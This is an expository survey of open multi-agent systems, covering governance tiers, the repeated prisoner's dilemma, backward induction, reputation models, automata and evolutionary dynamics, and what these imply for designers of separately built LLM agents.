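# Open multi-agent systems: cooperating with agents whose reasoning one does not control

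## What makes a multi-agent system open

In an open multi-agent system, agents interact without knowing one another's inner workings, and outsiders can add agents of their own. An agent is software that works towards a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Many current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that reads and writes ordinary language. The study of open systems began decades before such models, and it grew out of the problem of getting programs by different authors to work together.

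Suppose a shopper uses one company's agent to look for a used bicycle, and the owner of a bicycle sells through another company's agent. The two agents haggle by exchanging messages, then either agree on a price or end the negotiation. The company that built the shopper's agent is its designer. It chose the model, wrote the standing instructions and decided which actions the agent may take. It has no such control over the seller's agent, which is the counterparty, meaning an agent built by someone else that one's own agent deals with. The shopper is the agent's principal. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents with different owners, uses that word for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. If the two agents disagree, no person or supervising program has the authority to decide for both.

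Agents can already bargain like this over real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One seller's agent asked for about $75 for a broken folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. In a parallel run, a smaller Claude model represented the same seller against the same buyer and got only $38. The model behind an agent can evidently matter a good deal to those who deal with it. But every agent in that market was a Claude model, and Anthropic set their instructions and could have rewritten them if it wanted all 69 to bargain differently. The shopper's company in the first example cannot rewrite the instructions of the seller's agent, which is what makes that system "open" in the older sense of the word.

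### Who builds the agents

In *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong (1982) expected computer applications to be based on communication between sub-systems that different people had developed independently. They expected independent development because of competition, different goals and responsibilities, economics, and geographical distribution. These reasons are not technical, so better engineering would not remove them. The sub-systems would keep evolving, and would all share only the ability to communicate with one another.

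A sharper definition comes from Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, a survey of formal methods for writing the rules of such systems. They count a system as open if it has three features:

- The members' internal architectures are not public knowledge.
- The members do not necessarily share a notion of global utility, meaning a common measure of how well the system as a whole is doing.
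- Nobody can predict the members' behaviour and interactions in advance.

The first feature means that an outsider has no direct access to an agent's mental state and can only infer things about it. The second means that a member may break the system's rules when doing so serves its own goals. Together, these features limit what a rule can usefully require. Others can check from outside whether a member has followed the rule "deliver within three days", but not whether it has followed "intend to deliver". Artikis and Pitt therefore require that rules for open systems make no assumptions about members' internal workings.

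The Anthropic market had the second feature, because buyers and sellers wanted different prices. It also had some of the third, since nobody foresaw that one agent would buy its owner the same snowboard he already had, but it lacked the first. A system with a single designer can still have conflicting interests and surprising behaviour, but the designer can inspect the agents, find the fault and change them.

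In *Democracy in Open Agent Systems*, McBurney and Parsons define an open system as one that any software agent may join, subject only to stated conventions, such as using a common language and protocol or paying a deposit. These conditions apply to an agent's conduct. A deposit gives the agent something to lose, but the other members still do not know how it weighs that loss. McBurney and Parsons add that many open environments will have no hierarchy to settle whose goals prevail, or will have one that the participants contest.

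A company whose agents deal only with one another could miss out on the skills of specialised agents built elsewhere. In *The Wealth of Agents*, Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) simulated a population of developers who each built a specialised agent, and tested the agents on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. No specialist exceeded 35% accuracy alone. A system that split each task into parts and sent each part to a suitable specialist reached 70%. That was 12 percentage points above the median general-purpose agent, even though each generalist had several times a specialist's development budget. On a second benchmark, where every task was a web search, the combined system could do worse and cost more.

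This gain comes with a loss of control because, as Hanjie and colleagues point out, a multi-developer system cannot dictate what third parties deploy. Their simulation includes a small example of the problems this causes. Each agent came with a description of its abilities, which was often exaggerated because developers compete for traffic. The component that assigned work therefore had to learn from experience which agents were good at what.

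### Members that come and go

In a second sense, an open system is one that changes over time. Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023), in *Decision making in open agent systems*, distinguish three kinds of this openness. Agent openness means that agents leave and new or former members join. Task openness means that the tasks change. Type openness means that agents already in the system change in what they can do or how they decide. *PLATO* (2026) describes a closely related kind, "frame openness", which includes changes in an agent's goals and preferences. It credits work by Shehory in 2001 with defining openness as the addition of agents beyond the initial set.

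A system can be open in its membership but closed in its authorship. Eck, Soh and Doshi give the example of robots that fight wildfires. A robot may run out of suppressant and leave to recharge, or suffer damage and never return, so the others must plan for a changing team. A single fire service could still own and program every robot.

In the reverse case, the agents have separate, competing authors but the membership is fixed. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent then faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over things such as the price of a chair or the terms of a lease. Nobody joined or left once the final round began. Separate authorship made the system only partly open, because all the agents ran on one model, GPT-4o-mini, and differed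 only in their instructions. Agents from rival companies may also differ in their models and training.

Artikis and Pitt define openness independently of how agents enter and leave, which seems right for the problem of cooperation. The fire service can program its whole fleet to cooperate, however often the robots come and go, but a company whose agent deals with one permanent counterparty from another firm cannot program that counterparty. From here on, "open" without qualification therefore means separately built. Turnover still matters in that a counterparty that may soon leave has less reason to protect the relationship.

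Research on language-model agents has so far concentrated on systems with closed membership. *SoK* (2026), a review of such systems' security, examined 44 works that offer benchmarks. Forty-two use fixed membership, and the other two let agents create more agents only within limits and under one administrator. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about how newcomers gain entry or how trust changes as a system runs.

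### What a designer can still do

Systems whose agents have separate designers can be more or less open, depending on what common rules, if any, the designers have agreed on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents when they meet.

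Under *singular governance*, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and can repair the connections between agents. Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent in plain prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. The organisation can make the chatbot fill in a form instead, so that an empty "departure airport" field stops the booking until someone fills it in. It can also use different models for different agents so that they do not all share the same blind spots, or return the whole system to an earlier state after a failure.

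Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents within a shared framework, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform. Each designer still controls its own agent and can, for example, require human approval before the agent makes an irreversible commitment. Anything that affects the other agents has to go through the framework. Members can agree on what a word such as "deadline" means, test their agents together, keep records of past conduct and name an arbitrator. A designer cannot by itself inspect a counterparty's design or undo a commitment between organisations. Without joint tests, it can test its agent against imitations of likely counterparties, but the value of those tests depends on how accurate its guesses about the counterparties are.

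*Open environments* have no central authority, and their agents share no framework. Reid and colleagues advise designers to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, even if it seems cooperative at first. Evidence of good character builds up only over repeated dealings, and an adversary can fake it. Designers can control only their own agents' powers and exposure, though they can also help build voluntary standards.

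NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes Anthropic's work on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. One idea is to give agents digitally signed documents that verify a user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. These documents would show a counterparty what the agent has been told to do, but not how it will reason about those instructions.

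Despite the name of the last tier, a system in another tier can also be open by Artikis and Pitt's definition. A marketplace with strict rules falls under federated governance, but its rules can govern conduct and leave each member's reasoning to its own designer. (An agreement may oblige members to disclose which model they use, which reveals a little about that reasoning.) A system can also change tier without its owner deciding to rebuild it. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may run a service agent for human customers and class it as singular. Once a customer sends their own agent to the help desk, the system contains a member that the company does not control.

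### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has a standard model for the difficulty that separately built agents face. Suppose two agents trade by post. Each can cooperate by sending the goods it promised or defect by sending a worthless parcel, and each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with one's own agent's payoff first in each pair.

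| | Counterparty cooperates | Counterparty defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Own agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this example of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if its counterparty cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if its counterparty defects. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two agents that each maximise their own payoff get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating alone, and the game requires T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so two agents cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting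 each other. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which what is best for each agent alone is worse for the group.

Joint defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. An agent that switches to cooperation while the other defects lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. In an open system, a designer can change only their own agent without someone else's consent, so they cannot improve that agent's payoff once the system is in equilibrium.

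When the same two agents play the game repeatedly, a strategy is a rule that picks each move based on the moves so far, and an agent's result is its total payoff over all rounds. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this version with a computer tournament. The entrants, mostly experts in game theory, submitted decision rules, and each rule played each of the others for 200 rounds at the payoffs above. Tit-for-tat, a well-known rule for the repeated game, cooperates first and then copies the counterparty's previous move.

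### Three meanings of looking ahead

An agent looks ahead when it chooses an action by reasoning about later rounds, including how others will respond. People use phrases like "reasoning about the future" to mean at least three different things, and a short game against tit-for-tat shows the difference between two of them. Suppose the game lasts three rounds and the agent knows that its counterparty plays tit-for-tat.

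| Own agent's plan | Own payoffs by round | Own total | Counterparty's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect throughout | 5, 1, 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Cooperate throughout | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperate twice, then defect | 3, 3, 5 | 11 | 6 |

An agent that considers only the current round defects at once and finishes with 7 points. *Weighing later reward and retaliation* corrects that mistake. Constant defection gains two points in the first round (5 instead of 3) but loses two in each later round (1 instead of 3), so with two rounds still to come it loses two points overall. This foresight favours cooperation if the counterparty retaliates and enough rounds remain for the retaliation to outweigh the initial gain.

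*Working back from a known end* starts with the third and last round. A defection there goes unpunished, so the best plan against tit-for-tat is to cooperate twice and then defect. To follow this plan, the agent also needs to know which round is the last. If both agents know this and reason the same way, defection can spread to earlier rounds, by an argument game theorists call backward induction.

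Reid and colleagues use the term "last-mile betrayal" for a strategy in which an agent builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest. Real relationships seldom have a known last round, but an agent may still defect if one deal is worth more than everything the relationship is likely to bring afterwards.

*Predicting how others will learn or adapt* does not appear in the table because tit-for-tat never changes its rule. If the seller's agent from the bicycle example instead lowered its opening price a little after every failed sale, a buyer's agent that predicted this might refuse a fair $65 on Monday to be offered $55 on Tuesday. The buyer's agent would be using today's move to change the rule the seller's agent will follow tomorrow, whereas an agent that only fears retaliation takes that rule as given. The same skill can also support cooperation, as when an agent accepts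 a few poor rounds to teach a wary counterparty that cooperating is worthwhile.

Agents can also adapt without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues list "adaptation pressures" among the risks when agents from several organisations deal with one another repeatedly, because outcomes favour the strategies that extract more value, whether or not the principals approve of them. A designer who wants to forecast a counterparty's behaviour therefore has to estimate both how that agent reasons now and how its past successes are changing it.

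## Game theory: when looking ahead supports cooperation and when it destroys it

In the three-round game against tit-for-tat, the highest-scoring plan was to cooperate twice and then defect. Tit-for-tat does not look ahead, so it could not preempt the final defection. Another company's agent may anticipate that defection and may be planning to defect too.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Suppose two agents both know they will play exactly ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 points. An agent that defects only in round ten earns 32, from nine rounds at 3 points and one at 5. Defecting from round nine onwards earns only 30, because tit-for-tat retaliates in round ten.

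If the counterparty follows the same plan, cooperating for nine rounds as long as its partner does and then defecting, each agent earns 28. Either could do better by defecting from round nine, which earns 24 points in the first eight rounds, then 5, then 1, for a total of 30. But a counterparty that reasons the same way will also defect from round nine, and then an agent earns more by starting in round eight.

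| Both agents start defecting in | Each earns | An agent that starts one round earlier earns |
|---|---|---|
| No round | 30 | 32 |
| Round 10 | 28 | 30 |
| Round 9 | 26 | 28 |
| Round 8 | 24 | 26 |
| Round 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Round 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Round 1 | 10 | – |

An agent that starts defecting one round earlier gains 2 points if it does so alone, but both agents lose 2 points once both have done it. The process stops when both defect in every round and get 10 points each.

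Backward induction leads to the same result, defection in every round, without assuming that anyone cooperates to begin with. Round ten is the last, so defecting gives a higher payoff there whatever has happened before. In round nine, both agents know that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so defecting gives a higher payoff in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every round before it. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, give this argument for any finite number of rounds and call the outcome "clearly and dramatically inefficient".

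### What backward induction assumes

The argument requires both agents to know the number of rounds and to care only about their own points. It also depends on what they believe about each other. To treat round nine as free of consequences, an agent must believe that the counterparty will defect in round ten whatever happens. To treat round eight the same way, it must also believe that the counterparty expects the same of it. Each earlier round adds another layer of belief. Theorists cover all the layers by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that both agents choose whatever maximises their own expected total, both know this, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

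Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether these assumptions are coherent. An agent that sticks to backward induction must keep expecting its counterparty to defect, even after a long run of mutual cooperation that the argument had ruled out. Rabinowicz, among others, finds this unrealistic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some critics go further and call the assumptions self-defeating. If an agent can make its counterparty doubt its rationality by cooperating, and that doubt would lead to cooperation in almost every round, then a rational agent would do better to act "irrationally". The assumptions would then imply both that it should always defect and that it would gain by not doing so.

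*Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013) presents these objections alongside a theorem by Aumann. The theorem shows that common knowledge of rationality does imply play by backward induction in games where only one equilibrium would remain an equilibrium from any point onwards. The theorem and the objections are easier to reconcile than they look, because Aumann describes agents whose common knowledge is intact, whereas the critics ask what an agent should do once its counterparty's behaviour has undermined that knowledge. The critics' case seems more relevant to separately built agents, because neither designer can be sure that the other's agent is rational, let alone what it believes about everyone else's beliefs.

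### A game that may always continue

Theorists usually model a relationship without a known last round by giving it a continuation probability *c*, the chance after each round that another follows. If *c* is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, like the game above, but an agent in round ten still has a 0.9 chance of meeting the same counterparty again.

The first case is a counterparty that plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever. An agent that always cooperates with it expects 3 + 3*c* + 3*c*² + …, or 3/(1 − *c*). An agent that defects now gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *c*/(1 − *c*). Multiplying both totals by (1 − *c*) shows that cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*c*, or *c* ≥ 1/2.

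Because tit-for-tat forgives, the agent can also defect once, accept the retaliation and return to cooperation, earning 5 and then 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. The second round takes place only with probability *c*, so cooperation does at least as well when 3 + 3*c* ≥ 5, or *c* ≥ 2/3. Alternating between defection and cooperation indefinitely has the same threshold. Tit-for-tat therefore needs a longer relationship than grim trigger to sustain cooperation, with an average length of at least three rounds rather than two.

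Looking ahead can also weaken the threat behind tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects, the strategy requires the other to retaliate, and the two then take turns exploiting each other. With *c* at 0.9, the injured agent can expect about 26 points from that alternation and 30 from forgiving the defection. An agent that works this out will forgive, and a counterparty that predicts this has less reason to cooperate. Grim trigger does not have this problem, since defecting is the best reply to an agent that will defect forever.

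According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes little mathematical difference whether *c* is the chance that the game continues or a discount on later payoffs. An agent trained to prefer quick results would therefore behave much like one that expects the relationship to end soon.

Looking ahead supports cooperation in an open-ended game, because an agent always has future gains to lose by defecting, but it destroys cooperation in a game with a known last round.

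Looking ahead does not guarantee cooperation even in the open-ended game. Two agents that always defect are in equilibrium at any value of *c*, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Kreps and colleagues note that equilibria of the infinitely repeated game can produce any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both agents do better than under mutual defection. Some of those pairs give one agent most of the gain.

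The boundary between the two games is not obvious. Kavka, and later Carroll, argued that backward induction needs only a known upper limit on the number of rounds. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot deal with a customer more than 10¹² times, so by this argument they should cheat each other from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this confuses knowing an upper limit with knowing which round is the last possible one. Both parties would know the last possible round if they knew the chance of continuing after every round. If they know only a generous upper limit, they have no agreed round from which to work back.

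Becker and Cudd observed that backward induction can start even without a limit on the number of rounds, if the chance of continuing falls low enough and stays there, and both parties can calculate when that happens. But *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. For example, two delivery agents with a contract for ten shipments have a known end if renewal is ruled out, but may not have one if either suspects that the other hopes to renew.

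### Not knowing the counterparty's type

So far the agent has known how its counterparty decides. In an open system it usually has to guess among several types of counterparty, which differ in their goals and ways of deciding. In the simplest case, the counterparty is a tit-for-tat player with probability *p* and otherwise always defects, and the game lasts a known number of rounds *n*. The agent considers two plans. It can defect in every round, or it can cooperate until the last round and then defect, switching to permanent defection earlier if the counterparty defects.

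| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until the last round** | 3*n* + 2 | *n* − 1 |
| **Defect throughout** | *n* + 4 | *n* |

Cooperating gains 2*n* − 2 points if the counterparty reciprocates, which has probability *p*, and loses 1 point if it does not. Cooperating therefore does at least as well when *p*(2*n* − 2) ≥ 1 − *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/(2*n* − 1). The threshold falls from 1/3 for two rounds to 1/19 for ten because the possible gain grows with every round while the possible loss stays at 1 point. The loss stays that small only if the agent stops cooperating as soon as it meets defection. If it kept cooperating until the last round regardless, the threshold would be 1/3 for a game of any length.

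The agent could do better than either plan by defecting in round one to see which type it has met. This works because tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and the constant defector opens with defection, whatever the agent does. If it has met tit-for-tat, it cooperates through the retaliation and carries on as before. In the ten-round game this earns 31 against tit-for-tat and 10 against the constant defector. Opening with cooperation earns 32 and 9, so it is better only if *p* is at least 1/2. Defecting first fails against a grim-trigger counterparty, which never cooperates again after a defection, and in that case the agent should open with cooperation once *p* reaches 1/19. How readily a reciprocator forgives a first defection therefore affects how strangers will treat it.

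### A strategic agent that imitates a reciprocator

Kreps and colleagues replaced the constant defector, an unsophisticated opponent, with an agent that looks ahead and can imitate tit-for-tat for as long as that benefits it. In their main model, agent A believes there is a small probability *p* that agent B can only play tit-for-tat, and that B is otherwise strategic. A is also strategic, and both know the number of rounds. They proved that the number of rounds in which either agent defects is capped at a level that depends on *p* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. The result holds in every sequential equilibrium, meaning that each agent's plan is the best available from every point onwards, given beliefs that it revises as the game proceeds.

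The proof starts with the case where a strategic B departs from tit-for-tat. This reveals that B is strategic, so backward induction applies and both agents defect until the end. Before that happens, A can always choose to cooperate until B defects and then defect for the rest of the game. If B is a tit-for-tat player, this gains A 2 points a round over mutual defection for the rest of the game. If B is strategic, A loses at most 1 point. A's expected gain from this option therefore grows with the number of rounds remaining.

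A strategic B can share in that gain. By playing tit-for-tat, it stays within 5 points of whatever A earns, since tit-for-tat can be exploited only once before it retaliates. B can either defect for a single payoff of 5, followed by mutual defection, or keep cooperating for a total that grows with the number of rounds left. If enough rounds remain, it imitates tit-for-tat with certainty. A can predict this and has little reason to defect, since B would defect in return.

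Kreps and colleagues also worked out how early defection can begin, considering only equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both agents. At the payoffs used here, their formula rules out defection while more than 3 + 6/*p* rounds remain. If *p* is 1/10, this threshold is 63 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the agents cooperate for at least the first 937. With the same *p*, the formula guarantees no cooperation in a game of ten rounds. Kreps and colleagues describe such bounds as loose. When *p* is 1, so that B is certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last nine rounds, though A would defect only in the last.

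In the long game, A learns nothing about B's type from B's good behaviour during those first 937 rounds, because both types behave identically. This is the theory behind the "last-mile betrayal" that Reid and colleagues warn of. A long record of cooperation can give both sides good reason to keep cooperating without being evidence of what the counterparty will do at the end.

Cooperation can be rational even when A knows that B is strategic, as long as B is not sure that A knows. B then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving A, and A pretends to be deceived because A benefits too. Kreps and colleagues add further layers of such uncertainty and get the same result each time. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that B is not a tit-for-tat player.

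However, the kind of doubt matters. In a second model, each agent suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. The agents cooperate until the last few rounds in one equilibrium of this model, but not in others. If only one agent's preferences are in doubt, and everyone knows that the other has the ordinary payoffs, the only equilibrium is defection throughout. By contrast, a slight chance that one agent is bound to a reciprocating rule ensures a good deal of cooperation in a long game. For a designer, this suggests that a visible commitment to reciprocate could be more useful than a reputation for goodwill, but a counterparty has to believe in the commitment without being able to see how the agent reasons.

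Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged that it appeared to predict behaviour well. This result supports the model as an account of people, who have long experience of other people's habits. Separately built agents may have no such shared experience from which to estimate *p*.

### Agents that cannot count to the last round

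Another line of work keeps the known final round but limits the agents by modeling each one as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the agent's move, and the next state depends on the current one and on what the counterparty just did. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Grim trigger needs the same two, but once it starts defecting, it never stops.

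An automaton can count rounds only by moving through different states. Suppose one with nine states has cooperated for nine rounds with a partner that always cooperates. In round ten it must be in a state it has already used, so it is in a loop of states that all cooperate, and it will cooperate again. An automaton therefore needs at least ten states to cooperate nine times and then defect.

If both agents have between two and nine states, it is an equilibrium for both to play grim trigger. Neither has enough states to defect only in round ten, and defecting from round nine earns 30, the same as steady cooperation. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) credits this finding to Neyman in 1985, for any game with more rounds than the players have states. Tit-for-tat is less secure here than grim trigger. A five-state machine cannot count ten rounds, but its designer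 could choose a cycle that ends on round ten. If it cooperates four times, defects once and repeats the cycle, it defects in rounds five and ten and earns 31 against tit-for-tat.

Agents cooperate in every round only if the limit on memory binds both of them. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a game in which one player loses points for using memory and the other does not. In equilibrium, the first plays tit-for-tat, and the second cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over ten rounds, the second would score 32 and the first 27. The first could raise its score to 30 by defecting from round nine, but it would not benefit if the extra memory took away more than the 3 points gained. A designer who builds an agent that cannot count rounds has no way to impose the same limit on the counterparty, and the choice of whether to build such an agent is itself a game between designers.

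Over a long game, though, being exploited in the last round makes little difference to the average. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, proves that near-cooperative average payoffs can be an equilibrium when only the smaller machine has a limit, provided that its number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. The limit can be generous. *Computer Science and Game Theory* gives the rough form of his 1985 result: for a chosen number *k*, if both machines have between *n*^(1/*k*) and *n*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which each averages more than 3 − 1/*k* points a round. With *k* at 10 the average is above 2.9, even though the machines may have far more states than there are rounds. (The game has to be long enough for the chosen *k*.)

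Machines of that size have more than enough states to count the rounds, so cooperation depends on using those states for something else. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such results usually depend on "exhausting" the machine with a pattern of play so complicated that the machine needs all its states to follow it. Any noise would make the pattern collapse. That seems a serious weakness for agents that communicate over real networks, where messages arrive late or go missing.

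At the other extreme, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in 1994 that if both machines have at least 2^(*n*−1) states, the only equilibrium is defection in every round. For ten rounds that means 512 states, which take very little memory in any modern program.

Limiting players to simple machines can prevent cooperation. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studied the infinitely repeated game with players who want the highest average payoff and, among machines that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. If each player's machine must be optimal at every stage of the game, cooperation cannot be the outcome. When both machines always cooperate, neither uses the state that punishes defection, so each player would remove that state to simplify the machine, which would leave it open to exploitation. A designer who trims unused behaviour to simplify an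 agent could remove its deterrent in the same way.

Agents may also cooperate because they ignore small gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach in which an agent changes its plan only if the improvement would exceed some minimum. In the ten-round game, two agents that would not change their plans to gain 2 points would keep cooperating to the end.

### Strategies that spread through a population

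Evolutionary models do not assume that agents work out the best plan. Strategies that score above average become more common, much as developers might copy a successful agent. Axelrod's simulations of this kind are well known for showing that cooperation can succeed. But *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) traced that success to the restricted set of strategies, which gave the game many equilibria of pure cooperation and none of pure defection. When Nachbar kept the structure of the finite game, cooperation eventually died out, though partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

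Lindgren and Verendel added mutation, a small constant inflow of every strategy, and compared two sets of strategies. The simpler set contains only conditional cooperators. Each cooperates until a certain round or until the counterparty defects, whichever comes first, and then defects. In a ten-round game that began with full cooperation, the population went through much the same steps as those shown in the table at the start of this section. Agents that defected in round ten displaced those that never did, earlier defectors displaced them, and constant defection took over. Lindgren and Verendel proved that a population dominated by constant defectors is stable if the mutation rate is low enough.

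The larger set adds two kinds of agent. "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the counterparty does. "Followers" defect in the first round, but switch to conditional cooperation if the counterparty opened with cooperation. Both kinds stop cooperating after some chosen round. Among constant defectors, a Follower behaves like the others and earns the same, so selection does not remove Followers and they can slowly accumulate.

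With the payoffs used here, a Convincer that defects in round ten earns 29 against a Follower willing to cooperate to the end, and 8 against a constant defector. A constant defector earns 10 against either. The Convincer therefore earns more on average than the constant defector once Followers make up more than 2/21 of the population, or roughly one in ten. Cooperation then spreads until late defectors undercut it and the cycle repeats.

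In the simulations, these cycles persisted over a large range of payoffs even at very low mutation rates, and the range widened as the game got longer. One ten-round example had payoffs equivalent to about 4, 3, 0.6 and 0, which are slightly more favorable to cooperators than 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation took up a smaller share of the cycle as mutation became rarer. For some payoffs, a population of defectors was also stable, so whether a population cycled or settled into defection depended on where it began.

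Lindgren and Verendel's findings bear on the dispute about backward induction. In their population, instructions for responding to an unexpected offer of cooperation allow cooperation to return. These instructions make no difference until someone makes such an offer, and they have no role in an analysis that assumes common knowledge of rationality. Designers might therefore want to give an agent a sensible response to unexpected cooperation, even where the theory predicts that the agent will never need one.

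### Applying the theory to real agents

Designers have to learn the starting values for all of these models from experience. They can calculate that cooperating with a stranger is better than constant defection over ten rounds if at least one in 19 strangers is a reciprocator, but not what the actual proportion is. They also have to learn the continuation probability and what the counterparty believes about the end of the game. Even when these values are known, many of the models have both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, and give no reason to expect one over the other.

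Experiments with people show how hard it is to choose between the models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. This counts against the idea that they reason by backward induction from common knowledge of rationality. But cooperation that fails near the end could come from imitating a reciprocator, indifference to small gains or limits on memory. An observer cannot tell which from this pattern alone, and each calls for a different response. For example, telling a counterparty which round is the last could matter a great deal if it has been waiting to defect, but hardly at all if it ignores gains of 2 points.

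An agent that runs on a language model is a poor match for the small automata. It can keep a record of the game in its text and see that this is round ten of ten, so it is not bound by the limit on counting that sustains cooperation in theory. It may still not reason backwards from that information, and how models actually play a known last round has to be tested by experiment.

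## Why a designer cannot keep other agents from looking ahead

A designer who builds a short-sighted agent cannot make the counterparty short-sighted as well.

### The game between designers

Suppose two designers each release an agent, and the agents play ten rounds against each other. Each designer chooses either plain tit-for-tat or a "late defector", which plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects in the tenth regardless of earlier moves. The table gives both agents' total points, with one's own agent first.

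| | Counterparty is plain tit-for-tat | Counterparty is a late defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agent is plain tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 27, 32 |
| **Own agent is a late defector** | 32, 27 | 28, 28 |

The late defector earns more against either design, with 32 points instead of 30 against one and 28 instead of 27 against the other. If both designers therefore choose it, they get 28 points each, when they could have had 30. So the choice of design is also a prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are those of the one-round game plus 27 points, because each agent earns 27 points in the first nine rounds whatever the designers choose.

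Neither agent in this example does any reasoning. The late defector follows a fixed rule, and its designer did the thinking about round ten. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a similar case in a shared warehouse. The warehouse's designer programs robots to return every tool to its storage area and expects other firms' robots to do the same. Then a new designer builds a robot that saves time by leaving tools lying about, which causes other robots to fail at their tasks. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that the robot needs little intelligence for this, as long as its designer cares only about its own results. A ban on agents that plan would therefore miss part of the problem, because a designer can do the planning before release.

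The outcome also depends on which designs are available. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models two people who each pick an AI agent to act for them, and computes the equilibria for each set of agents they might choose from. In the example above, both sides get 30 while plain tit-for-tat is the only design available, but 28 once late defectors appear. Designers would then have a reason to release agents that defect from round nine, and later from round eight. The unravelling that backward induction predicts can therefore happen over successive product releases, even if no agent reasons backwards.

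The cost of running a model may slow the process down. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) models players who choose which language model to send into a game, and weighs the cost of running the model against what it wins. On that basis, a model that thinks at length about the last round is worth using only if the thinking costs less than the 2 points it gains. This could protect small transactions from elaborate scheming, but an agent can follow a fixed rule to defect in round ten at almost no cost.

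### Evidence on what designers would choose

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) warns that competitive pressure could push a system towards a worse equilibrium if aggressive agents do well. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested this with three language models and three repeated social dilemmas, which involved paying for a public good, averting a shared risk and using a common resource. Each model wrote strategies in ordinary language, some selfish and some collective, and then translated them into code. When agents tended to imitate the strategies that earned more, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups, and welfare was low.

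That supports the incentive argument, although it may overstate the danger for two agents that deal only with each other. In a large group, an agent that stops contributing to punish one defector also hurts everyone who cooperated, which doesn't happen when two agents play tit-for-tat.

By contrast, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) found that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents. Participants chose one of five agents to play for them in a game where group members must together contribute enough money or risk losing what they have kept. Some agents always contributed, one never did, and others responded to what other members contributed. Participants saw the agents labeled only with letters, not descriptive names. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the agent acts as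 a commitment, since its owner cannot change course during the game or react emotionally to what others do.

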